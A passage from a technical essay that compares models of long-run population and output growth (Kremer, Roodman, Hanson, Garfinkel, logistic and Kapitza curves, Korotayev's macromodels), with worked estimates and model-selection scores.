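Kremer also shows how to find both exponents, using an idea he credits to the economist Robert Lucas. The modern economy provides a different equation, the semi-endogenous steady state, in which technology grows at ψn/(1−φ). Kremer takes technology growth as 2 percent a year and population growth as 1 percent, which gives

ψ = 2(1−φ)

From the Malthusian past, with B = 1 and γ = 1/3, he has

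ψ − (1−φ)/3 = 1

Replacing ψ in the lower equation gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1. So 1−φ is 3/5, φ is 2/5 and ψ is 6/5.

The modern economy determines the ratio of ψ to 1−φ, while the Malthusian economy determines a weighted difference between them. The method works if the exponents haven't changed, but the answer depends heavily on the numbers that go into it:

| B | Land's share | Growth of technology ÷ growth of research input | φ | ψ |
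|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2 (Kremer's choice) | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.55 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.27 | −2.2 | 0.87 |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.27 | −6.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 1/3 | 0.27 | No solution with φ below 1 | – |

Changing only B, from 1 to 0.55, nearly halves ψ. Doubling the population then raises the rate of invention by 58 percent, whereas with Kremer's figures it more than doubles the rate.

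The ratio matters even more. Kremer's value of 2 depends on the assumption that research grows only as fast as population. But the American research input that Bloom and colleagues measured grew 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, according to Erdil and colleagues. Dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives a ratio of 0.27. Kremer's ratio is also hard to reconcile with Jones's growth accounting, in which population growth plays a small role. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which applies the same method to progress in algorithms, notes that the ratio of growth rates exactly equals the ratio of exponents only when technology grows at a constant rate.

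With a ratio of 0.27 and a land share of one third, the two equations have no sensible solution, because Malthusian growth accelerates only if ψ/(1−φ) is greater than land's share. If both figures are right, the exponents must have changed, since these values imply that population growth in the past should have slowed down. But the conflict isn't decisive. Erdil and colleagues fitted the American data with a model that explicitly includes chance and, assuming research has some positive effect, got a ratio of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056. One third is only about one and a half standard errors above that.

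### Roodman's formula

Roodman gets a value of φ from B alone by making stronger assumptions. He assumes that output funds research and that people, machines and skills all grow through reinvested output. He leaves out land. He also ignores depreciation, which matters less as growth speeds up.

The earlier two-input version of his model shows how this works. Without land, output is simply Y = A·K, where K combines people, machines and skills. The growth rate of K is then proportional to A, and that of technology to K·A^φ. With φ below 1, the two growth rates settle into a fixed proportion, so K·A^φ must rise in step with A. It follows that K rises as A^(1−φ) and Y as A^(2−φ). Growth is proportional to A, and therefore to Y^(1/(2−φ)), so

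B = 1/(2−φ), or φ = 2 − 1/B

For B = 0.55 this gives a φ of 0.18. Roodman's own formula comes from an approximation that gives all the inputs a shared exponent:

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

The two formulas nearly agree when B is close to one half, but at B = 1 the two-input calculation gives 1 and Roodman's formula gives 1.5. Roodman gets a φ of 0.20 from his preferred fit, with a standard error of 0.18. His formula gives φ values between −0.31 and 0.46 for the B estimates from his four versions of the output record. He describes a φ near zero as roughly constant returns to investment in technology, meaning that the same research spending adds about the same amount to technology however advanced technology already is.

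This φ is much higher than the values from the Malthusian formula with ψ = 1, though both start from almost the same B. The difference comes mainly from how income behaves in each. In Roodman's simplified economy, growth can become ten times as fast only if output per unit of input also becomes ten times as high. In his historical series, the growth rate of world output rose about tenfold between 5000 BCE and 1400, while income per person rose by only a third. Before 1800, births only slightly exceeded deaths, so a slight rise in income could speed up population growth a great deal. The simplified economy ignores deaths and wear and tear, which may be acceptable close to an explosion but is a poor description of most of the record used to estimate B. The Malthusian formula fits that part of the record better, even though it leaves φ undetermined.

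### The American estimate

The best-known modern estimate of φ is much lower. In the published version of their study, Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that 1−φ was 3.1 for the United States between 1930 and 2015, assuming that ψ is 1. This implies that φ is −2.1.

Bloom and colleagues measure research input by national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but includes software, books, music and films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. In the 2017 version of their paper, they found that this input had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. Technology growth had meanwhile fallen by a little less than half, so growth per researcher was down by a factor of 41.

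To compare this estimate with his own φ of 0.2, Roodman measured research in goods instead of people, dividing spending by consumer prices rather than wages. Wages had risen faster than prices, so measured research input now grew faster for the same amount of progress, and the estimate fell from −2.1 to −3.0. This widened the gap between the two values of φ.

The choice of research input can account for a difference of this size. In a steady state with ψ = 1, 1−φ is the growth of research input divided by the growth of technology. If the input is the whole population, growing at 1 percent, American technology growth of 1.41 percent gives a φ of 0.29. If it is the number of researchers, growing at 5.15 percent, φ is −2.7. The true value may lie between the two. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of a young field tend to grow faster than broad ones because they start from a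 lower base. Official research budgets were small in the 1930s and left out much of the tinkering by mechanics and farmers, who are included in a count of the whole population.

The returns to research may also have changed over time. Roodman concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years, but that there is no clear trend over the longer run. His fit can't really show whether there was a trend, because it uses one exponent for all twelve thousand years. Kremer's best-supported population figures imply a B of 0.2 from 10,000 BCE to 1500, but about 1.7 from the year 1 to 1800. If ψ is 1 and land's share is one third, φ would be −1.4 in the first period and 3.1 in the second. Few people would believe that research changed that much, so the calculation mostly shows how errors in B become much larger errors in φ.

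The American estimate implies that ideas quickly get harder to find, but it is consistent with thousands of years of accelerating population growth even if returns to research never changed. In the Malthusian formula with B = 0.55 and ψ = 1, the estimated φ of −2.1 requires a land share of 0.45/3.1, or about 0.15. That is well within the range Kremer considers, and both calculations measure research in people. This consistency isn't evidence that φ was −2.1 in the past, since a different land share would fit a different φ equally well.

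The American figure also has an identification problem. In Bloom and colleagues' data, technology and research input rose together so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating ψ from φ, 67 yearly figures carry only about as much information as three uncorrelated ones. When they estimated both exponents instead of setting ψ to 1, they got a ψ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and a 1−φ of 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. They couldn't reject a ψ of zero at the 5 percent level, and they conclude that these data give only weak evidence that the measured research input affects productivity at all. This also makes it easier to defend the view that the people-free model was right and φ has since fallen. Other evidence would be needed to show that having more inventors leads to more inventions.

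Recent work has revised the estimate and questioned what it measures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a revision of 1−φ from 3.1 to 2.4, which raises φ to −1.4, with ψ still assumed to be 1. In the Malthusian formula this would require a land share of 0.19. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now get more patents for each unit of research input than they did four decades ago. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the effect of research on productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It infers that new technology is going out of date faster, and finds signs of growing rivalry between firms.

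Patents aren't a uniform measure of ideas, and manufacturing is only part of the economy, so neither study overturns the finding that total research has grown much faster than total productivity. But if research has outpaced productivity because firms increasingly make one another's products obsolete, then the American φ partly measures competition in a modern economy, and there is less reason to apply it to farming societies.

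### What else the population exponent picks up

Even a correct ψ might not measure how an extra person would affect research if nothing else changed. Many other things that help people invent grew along with population, and a model that includes only population will attribute their effects to it.

Suppose the share of people who invent doubled each time world population rose tenfold. The number of inventors would then be proportional to population to the power 1.3. If invention is proportional to the number of inventors, ψ in the population equation is 1.3 rather than 1. With B at 0.55 and a land share of one third, φ falls from −0.35 to −1.25. A fairly modest increase in the share of inventors would therefore account for about half the gap with the American estimate of −2.1.

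Trade could have had a similar effect. Kremer's equation treats the world as one pool of inventors, but before ocean travel many people had no way to learn of discoveries made elsewhere. As trade routes opened, the number of people who could share ideas grew faster than the population. Kremer mentions the economist Simon Kuznets's argument that people in cities invent more because they meet more often and specialize. He also cites growth models in which larger markets raise the reward for inventing. Duplication works against all of these effects, since a larger population contains more people trying to solve the same problem.

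| Influence | Effect on the measured ψ | Data that could separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and trade | Raises it if the connected population grew faster than the total | Dates when regions came into contact, with population and techniques before and after |
| Cities | Raises it if people in cities invent more | Inventions per person in large and small towns at the same date, with records of where inventors were born |
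| Larger markets | Raises it if inventors respond to sales | Invention before and after a canal, railway or tariff change that altered the market but not the population |
| Literacy | Raises it if literacy spread as population grew; written records may also raise φ | Signatures in marriage registers, school records and the dates when towns got printing presses |
| More people inventing | Raises it | Counts of inventors and researchers from patents, occupations and payrolls |
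| Duplication | Lowers it | How often several people made the same discovery independently |

Comparing places at the same date is useful because they can have similar technology but different populations. But the comparison is distorted if the more populous places are poorer and poor people invent less. Kremer calculates that, with a land share of one third, a sudden rise in population would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. With a land share of 0.1 and a labor share of 0.6, it would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. Effects that strong would be extreme, but a weaker effect would still make estimates of ψ from comparisons of rich and poor countries too low.

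Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents but decided the data were too sparse. Eurasia accounts for most of the world's population throughout, so fitting the model to Eurasia alone changes little. For the Americas before European contact, McEvedy and Jones give population figures for only seven dates, four of them before 4000 BCE. The most useful evidence for separating ψ from φ would come from events that changed population but left technology largely unchanged, such as plagues.

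## Comparing smooth acceleration with a sequence of step changes

A step-change model is a stronger alternative to smooth acceleration than constant growth is. In this model, the growth rate rose in a few jumps, around the beginnings of farming and of industry, and was otherwise roughly steady or irregular.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits such a model to the whole record, which Hanson believed no one had tried before. The May 2000 revision uses De Long's output series, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE.

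His simplest model adds several exponential curves together. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every 1,000 years, and a new one of 1 unit inside it doubles every 100 years. At first the new economy is too small to notice, and total output grows by about 0.07 percent a year. The two are equal after about 1,100 years, and total growth then approaches 0.7 percent a year. The new economy's share rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 700 years, which looks like a jump in a history covering many thousands of years, even though neither economy's growth rate changes.

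Hanson needed four curves to get a good fit. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only to make the industrial transition slow enough. He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the total is simply x + y. The total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so the transition between modes is sharper when a is larger.

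| Mode | Doubling time, four added curves | Became the largest | Doubling time, three combined curves | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the three-curve version. In it, a is 2.4 for the change to farming, which he explains by farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labor. For the change to industry, a is only 0.094. Industry's weight therefore takes about 430 years, centred on 2020, to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so Hanson's preferred step model describes growth over the last two centuries as smooth acceleration.

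Both versions fit much better than a hyperbola, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent against 10 percent. But each has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only three, so they should fit better. More impressively, the four-curve model, when fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-curve model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020.

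The three-curve model has done worse since. Its fitted values imply growth of about 5 percent a year in 2000, rising to 5.5 percent by 2019, while actual growth averaged less than 4 percent. The recent slowdown is therefore a problem for this model as well as for Roodman's.

Hanson then asked what another mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the three-curve model, each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting each mode's own doublings instead gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson acknowledged that physical limits might prevent any faster mode, and two past transitions are very few for estimating the size of a third.

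### Garfinkel's test of the years between the jumps

Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* compares steady acceleration with a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which he calls a phase transition. This transition could be the removal of a barrier, a tipping point or a new feedback loop, and it could take a few centuries.

Garfinkel's main statistical point is that a fit to the whole record can't separate smooth acceleration from step changes. If growth was zero until 1700 and a steady 2 percent afterward, a regression of growth on population will still find a B above zero. He therefore fitted the hyperbolic equation to Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE and added later dates one at a time. B wasn't significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

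When he gave long intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period. But this depended largely on one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which covers the start of farming. Without it, B was again not significantly above zero until around the Industrial Revolution. He put little trust in any of these results because he considered many of the figures close to guesses. He concluded that we know very little about pre-industrial growth rates, and that the phase transition fits what we do know at least as well as smooth acceleration does.

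Roodman replied that Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth too narrowly. Garfinkel's essay mostly tests whether B is 1, but Roodman thought it should test whether B is above zero. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had started by testing B = 1 and only partly rewrote the essay, and he still used the strict definition when interpreting radiocarbon evidence.

This weakens the archaeological half of his case more than the regressions. A region whose growth falls short of B = 1 may still be consistent with B = 0.3, so the archaeological conflict with hyperbolic growth is less serious than it first appears. The regressions don't have this problem, since they also failed to find a B above zero, but that doesn't show that there was no acceleration. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes constant growth, but also a B of 0.4, which is clearly explosive.

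### Extra parameters and uneven regions

Roodman also argued that neither side could claim a better fit without an explicit model of the errors. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, since his own model had underpredicted output in 1820. But he knew of no simple set of equations that produces such episodes and in which the economy's present state determines its next change. Garfinkel pointed to two-sector models, like Hansen and Prescott's, which do produce a transition, though the modeller has to choose its date.

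The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who commented at length on Garfinkel's essay, objected that a model with three exponential eras has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so its best version will fit better even if growth was smooth. When he fitted two spliced exponentials to artificial histories generated by smooth but noisy models, the results looked fine. He also thought that people took three eras seriously mainly because of a popular belief in two great revolutions, and that Garfinkel couldn't rely on that belief to suggest the model and then dismiss other old guesswork about growth.

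Christiano suggested that apparent jumps could come from uneven growth between places. If a small region grows much faster than the rest of the world, it hardly affects the total until it is large, and then world growth rises quickly. The arithmetic is the same as when Hanson adds curves together, except that each curve represents a region instead of a growth mode. A sharp rise in the world total therefore doesn't prove that anything changed suddenly anywhere.

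Garfinkel answered that growth in each of the three eras was more likely to have been irregular, below a rough upper limit, than cleanly exponential. Foragers who moved camp could accumulate little capital, for example, and farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. He listed seven such differences between farming and industrial economies. Christiano replied that a long list makes a jump less likely unless something explains why all seven changed together, because changes at different times would have a gradual combined effect. Garfinkel thought they had changed within a few centuries, perhaps because one change set off another.

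Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about the years after 1500. Christiano thought three exponentials fitted this period terribly, and it has the best data. Garfinkel said that a phase transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials while it is happening, and that American crops such as maize and potatoes had raised populations in the Old World, which was arguably a one-off event. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the phase transition harder to test, because a model that allows any shape of growth from 1500 to 1900 isn't supported by fitting those years.

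### A comparison on Kremer's figures

A fair comparison needs to charge each model for its flexibility. One common method is the Bayesian information criterion, a form of penalized likelihood. If errors follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, the score is, apart from a constant that is the same for every model,

score = (sum of squared errors) / σ² + k × ln(n)

where k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of observations and a lower score is better. With ten observations, ln(n) is 2.3, so an extra parameter has to reduce the first term by more than 2.3 to be worth having.

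Kremer's table includes eleven dates with population roughly doubling from each to the next. Using only these dates keeps the many modern rows from having too much influence. The smooth model is a line fitted to the logarithms of growth and starting population. Its B of 0.53 is close to Roodman's estimate. The step model has two jumps, placed where they fit best.

| Interval | Population, millions | Recorded growth per year | Smooth model | Two jumps |
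|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 4 to 7 | 0.009% | 0.022% | 0.009% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 to 14 | 0.069% | 0.029% | 0.084% |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 14 to 27 | 0.066% | 0.043% | 0.084% |
| 2000–1000 BCE | 27 to 50 | 0.062% | 0.060% | 0.084% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 to 100 | 0.139% | 0.084% | 0.084% |
| 500 BCE–200 CE | 100 to 190 | 0.092% | 0.121% | 0.084% |
| 200–1200 | 190 to 360 | 0.064% | 0.170% | 0.084% |
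| 1200–1750 | 360 to 720 | 0.126% | 0.239% | 0.084% |
| 1750–1875 | 720 to 1,325 | 0.488% | 0.345% | 0.646% |
| 1875–1950 | 1,325 to 2,516 | 0.855% | 0.476% | 0.646% |

The smooth model has two parameters, s and B. The two-jump model has five: three growth rates and the dates of the two jumps. Its sum of squared errors is 0.85, against 3.81 for the smooth model.

The score also needs a value for σ, which has to cover both mistakes in the figures and real shocks such as plagues. When population about doubles, an independent error of 10 percent in each figure changes the logarithm of the growth rate by about 0.22. The scores are then:

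| Model | k | 10% error | 20% error | 30% error | 40% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 1 | 285.9 | 73.2 | 33.8 | 20.0 |
| Smooth acceleration | 2 | 83.6 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| One jump | 3 | 112.0 | 33.2 | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Two jumps | 5 | 29.1 | 15.9 | 13.5 | 12.6 |

If we assume a typical error of 10 or 20 percent, the two-jump model does much better than smooth acceleration. At 30 percent they do equally well, and at 40 percent smooth acceleration does better. Each row uses the same data and varies only the assumed error. HYDE's range of plus or minus 75 percent for the year 1 suggests that a typical error could easily be 30 percent or more in the ancient figures, though it is far smaller for 1950.

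The scatter in the figures does not settle the size of the errors. From 4000 BCE to 1750, recorded growth varies around its average by only about as much as population errors of 15 percent would produce. But the figures for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, each close to double the one before, which looks more like a compiler's rule than four separate estimates. If so, whoever filled in the gaps partly created the steady growth that favours the step model.

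Without the first interval, which is the least certain, the step model needs only one jump and still scores better than the smooth model unless errors exceed about 42 percent. For the period from 4000 BCE to 1750 alone, the fitted B is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.09, consistent with Garfinkel's regressions.

A test on later data gives the opposite ranking. Fitted only to the intervals up to 1750, the smooth model predicts growth of 0.18 percent a year for 1750 to 1875 and 0.23 percent for 1875 to 1950. The step model, fitted to the same intervals, includes one jump and predicts 0.08 percent for both periods. Both models' predictions are much too low, but the step model's are worse because it has no way to predict when another jump will come. To forecast as well as the smooth model, a step model needs a rule for new jumps, and the parameters of that rule must be counted too.

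The smooth model's errors also come in runs. It predicts too little growth for four intervals in a row after 4000 BCE, then too much for three, then too little for two. A step model would lead us to expect such runs, but with only ten intervals, a random order would produce as few runs about one time in five. Kremer found stronger signs of this pattern in his longer series. When he allowed breaks at 200 BCE and 1970, the Durbin–Watson statistic for the years between them rose to 1.73, much closer to the 2 that unrelated errors would give. He also warned that searching for the best place to put a break makes it too easy to find one. This applies to the two jumps here as well, so counting each date as one ordinary parameter is probably too lenient.

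### A third jump

If the step model is right, growth could still jump again, since it has already jumped twice. Garfinkel thought that this view of history, taken alone, would give better than even odds of at least one more jump. He gave no date, however, and any estimate of the date depends on how we count opportunities for a jump.

Christiano prefers to measure time in doublings of output. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019. Two jumps in that many doublings is a rate of 13 percent per doubling. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, the chance of another jump by 2100 is about 40 percent. Starting the count just before farming inflates this estimate, and adding Hanson's nearly nine doublings from the hunting era lowers it to under 30 percent. Counting calendar years since 10,000 BCE instead gives about 1 percent. How time is measured matters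 far more here than whether growth is modeled as steps or a curve.

Hanson suggests a reason to think the timing of jumps depends on the economy's size. A new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, or each unit of economic activity may bring another chance of discovering one. Jumps would then come faster as the economy grew, and over a long period they would resemble smooth acceleration. The average strength of that acceleration can be measured. In the three-curve model, growth became about 250 times as fast after output had risen about 480-fold in the hunting era, which corresponds to a B of about 0.9.

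Roodman points out that such a sequence of steps, if continued indefinitely, also reaches infinity at a finite date. If every mode lasts nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last, a 57-year industrial mode is followed by one of 20 weeks and then one of 22 hours. All the modes after the industrial one take less than five months in total. Roodman objects that Hanson's summed curves place the seeds of every later revolution among our ancestors two million years ago, each growing on its own schedule. A model in which jumps depend on the size of the economy avoids this problem, but it is also much closer to smooth acceleration.

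A smooth past doesn't guarantee more acceleration either, as the decline in population growth since 1963 shows. The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* takes a sensible middle position, treating smooth acceleration as an uncertain best guess and saying that a history of separate modes would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century. Much of that case comes from growth theory, which predicts what happens if machines can replace people in both research and production. That prediction could be right even if growth before 1750 was flat.

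## Fitting models in which growth levels off

World population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, which neither a hyperbola nor a series of ever-faster growth modes predicts. Other models include a slowdown. To forecast with one, the modeller has to estimate where growth will stop, usually long before it does.

### The logistic curve and its ceiling

The oldest of these models is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century. With p for population and M for the largest population possible,

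growth rate of p = r·(1 − p/M)

A very small population grows at almost the full rate r. Growth falls to half of r when p is half of M, and to zero when p reaches M. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

p = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − h)))

where h is the date at which population is half its ceiling. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, or 147 years if r is 3 percent.

In a logistic curve, the number of people added each year rises until the population reaches half its limit, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start. A single logistic curve therefore can't fit ten thousand years in which the percentage rate mostly rose. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* fits the record before 1700 by changing the minus sign in Verhulst's logistic equation to a plus, which makes growth explosive instead of levelling off.

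To estimate M, we measure how quickly the growth rate falls as population rises, then extend that line until growth reaches zero. Early on, the growth rate has fallen very little, so small errors in measuring it can change the estimate a lot. Suppose r is 3 percent and M is 20 units. Growth is then 2.85 percent when population is 1 unit and 2.70 percent when it is 2. If each of those rates could be off by 0.05 percentage points, the estimate of M could be anywhere from 13 to 57 units.

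### Ceilings that populations passed

The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910. According to *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, they did the calculations in 1919, so every later census tested their curve. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up* gives the curve's ceiling as about 200 million, which the country passed in 1968.

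The census counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* are enough to reconstruct roughly what they did. A logistic curve through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 has a ceiling of 197 million. It comes within 4 percent of each of the next four censuses, and for 1930 it gives 122.4 million against a count of 122.8 million. But for 1970 it gives 168 million against a count of 203 million. There was almost no sign in the first forty years of forecasts that the ceiling was too low.

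The same method gives a ceiling of 182 million from the censuses of 1800, 1870 and 1940, and 342 million from those of 1820, 1910 and 2000. A fit on the Texas A&M page to all the counts up to 2000 gives a ceiling of 443 million.

Pearl's forecasts of world population did no better. He first estimated a limit of 2 billion, which the world had passed by 1930. Time's *Flattened Population* describes a later curve that would level off at 2.6 billion after some 160 years. World population passed that figure in the early 1950s.

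Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) argue in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* that such failures occur because people, unlike most animals, keep inventing ways to raise the limit on their population. They therefore add logistic curves together. For England, they use one curve that levels off at 5 million, centred on 1540, and another that adds 48 million, centred on 1892. For Japan, the first curve levels off at 33 million before the country opened to Western technology, and the second adds 103 million.

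These curves describe the past well, but the new ceilings have not been much more accurate than the old ones. England had over 56 million people at its 2021 census, more than the combined ceiling of 53 million. Japan's population peaked at about 128 million, short of the projected 136 million, and is now falling. No sum of rising logistic curves can reproduce that decline. For the United States, Marchetti and colleagues needed four curves. They drew another logistic through the midpoints of the four and got a ceiling of about 390 million, but they called the exercise "acrobatic" and said that other fits were equally good.

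*Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) simplified this with a single population curve whose ceiling itself rises along a logistic curve. The modeller still has to choose the ceiling's final height. Like the step-change models, multi-stage logistics need a rule for when the next rise will begin, and nobody has found one.

### Kapitza's rounded hyperbola

The physicist Sergey Kapitza wanted a model that was hyperbolic in the past but stayed finite in the future. In a strict hyperbola, the number of people added each year is

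C / (T − t)²

which becomes infinite at date T. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

C / ((T − t)² + τ²)

Far from T the extra term hardly matters. Close to T it keeps the denominator above zero, so yearly growth peaks at C/τ² and then declines as gradually as it rose. Adding up the yearly growth gives

p = (C/τ) · arccot((T − t)/τ)

Population in Kapitza's model levels off at πC/τ, exactly twice the population at T. He set τ at 45 years, a human lifespan in his account, because he thought growth could not keep speeding up over periods shorter than a life. In his view, the spread of knowledge drives growth, and limits within society, rather than shortages of food or land, end it. In his later version, T is 2000, when the world had 6 billion people, and population levels off at 10 to 12 billion.

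With T = 2000 and τ = 45, yearly growth in Kapitza's model is only 0.8 percent below the hyperbola's in 1500, because (T − t)² is then 250,000 and τ² is 2,025. The gap is 17 percent in 1900 and 45 percent in 1950. Even the gap in 1900 would have been hard to detect at the time. HYDE's margin of error for that year is 5 percent of the population, and an error that size changes the estimated growth since 1875 by more than a quarter.

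In practice the two models are even harder to tell apart, because anyone fitting a hyperbola would adjust C and T to suit the data. The next table compares the hyperbola 200 billion / (2025 − t), which the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner proposed in 1975, with Kapitza's curve from the 1990s, which has C = 186 billion, T = 2007 and τ = 42.

| Year | Hyperbola, infinite in 2025 (billions) | Kapitza, levelling off at 14 billion (billions) |
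|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 1700 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1900 | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| 1950 | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| 1980 | 4.44 | 4.43 |
| 1990 | 5.71 | 5.25 |
| 2000 | 8.00 | 6.2 |

The two curves stay within 6 percent of each other for almost five centuries, though one grows to infinity and the other levels off at 14 billion. Their growth rates separate a little sooner and are 2.2 and 1.7 percent, respectively, in 1980. So nobody can see this kind of saturation in the historical record until it has nearly arrived. Kapitza's model is not the only one with this problem. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* lists several other curves, including delayed logistics, that follow the hyperbola until about 1960 and then bend away. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky 2009) considers whether the change was a phase transition, like water freezing, rather than a gradual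 bend.

Now that growth has slowed, Kapitza's later version matches current figures surprisingly well. It gives 8.0 billion people and growth of 0.80 percent in 2026, close to the actual 8.3 billion and 0.83 percent. It fits the preceding decades less well, as its growth rate peaks at 1.6 percent in 1981, while the actual rate peaked at over 2 percent almost two decades earlier.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth* rejects Kapitza's curve for another reason. It plots 1 divided by population, which falls in a straight line if growth is strictly hyperbolic, and finds that the line for 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030. The paper infers that yearly growth should peak in 2030 rather than 2000. But under Kapitza's curve, 1 divided by population departs from a straight line long before T. His population grows by 1.36 percent a year in 1950, and a strictly hyperbolic curve with that growth rate in 1950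 would reach infinity in 2024. A straight line that reaches zero near 2030 is therefore roughly what his model predicts.

### Population, surplus and literacy

Kapitza's equation describes a slowdown without saying what people do differently. Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina tried to include more of the mechanism in their world-system macromodels. Let m be the income per person at which population neither grows nor shrinks, and S the surplus, meaning income per person above m. The basic model is

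growth rate of p = a·S

growth rate of S = b·p

output = (m + S)·p

This is Kremer's feedback loop with income free to rise, and population grows faster when incomes are higher because fewer people die.

Multiplying out the growth rates shows that p and S both rise each year by an amount proportional to S·p, so they rise in a fixed ratio. Once both are far above their starting values, S is roughly proportional to p. The population growth rate is then proportional to population, which gives a strict hyperbola. Most output is by then surplus, S·p, which is proportional to p². Output therefore follows 1/(T − t)², which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1/2.

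*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, by Korotayev and Malkov, fits simple and squared hyperbolas to Maddison's output and population figures for the years 1 to 1973. All four fits have an R² above 0.995, but the fitted curves reach infinity in 1987 and 2006 for output, and in 2014 and 2065 for population. A year-by-year simulation of the paper's equations has an R² of 0.9986 for output and 0.992 for population.

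The printed constants can't have produced those results, because they make the modeled population grow toward infinity around 1600. Reducing *a* by a fifth brings the model close to the actual totals for 1973, so the printed value is probably a mistake. Even with that change, the model gives fewer than 700 million people in 1800, compared with 900 million in Kremer's series. An error of that size so early in the series barely lowers R².

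The starting surplus also depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The paper subtracts $440, its value for m, from Maddison's 2001 estimate of income in the year 1, $444, which leaves about $4. That value of m is a guess that adds 10 percent to Maddison's $400 for subsistence to cover the upkeep of complex societies. With Maddison's later income estimates, the surplus starts at $27 and falls by half over the first millennium, when the model requires it to grow.

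Stopping at 1973 matters even more, because the preferred output curve gives $493 trillion for 2000, about 13 times the actual figure. Korotayev and Malkov openly limit this version of the model to the earlier period, and they show that population growth rose with income only up to about $3,000 per person and then fell as income rose further. The limit is reasonable for describing the past, but it leaves out the years that could distinguish an explosion from a slowdown.

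The extended model adds L, the share of people who can read:

growth rate of p = a·S·(1 − L)

growth rate of L = c·S·(1 − L)

The equation for S stays the same. As more people, and especially more women, get an education, they have fewer children, and population growth reaches zero when everyone can read. Dividing one equation by the other shows that L always grows c/a times as fast as p, so

L = λ·p^(c/a)

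where λ is a constant. Population therefore stops at the size that makes L equal to 1. If c equals a, a world where half the people can read already has half its final population. *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model* (2015) finds that education affects population growth noticeably only near this limit, and that growth before it is hyperbolic. The ceiling is thus as hard to see in early population totals as Kapitza's is, although literacy figures could reveal it sooner.

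A good fit doesn't show that literacy was the cause. The shares of people who live in cities or have access to contraception also rose with income and can't exceed 100 percent, so either could replace L in the equations. In this model, literacy stops the population explosion, but the surplus still grows at b·p. The world has more than twice as many people as in 1973, so the surplus should now be growing more than twice as fast, yet growth in world output has slowed since the 1960s.

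The case for such compact models rests on an analogy with gases. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in a vessel, but a few simple equations predict pressure and temperature very well. Korotayev and Malkov suggest that world history might likewise be simpler in total than in its parts, and that a simple law at least gives historians something to measure departures from. This is a fair defence of simplicity, but world history, unlike an experiment on a gas, can't be repeated, and a shock such as plague can affect many people at once. The totals therefore contain few independent observations.

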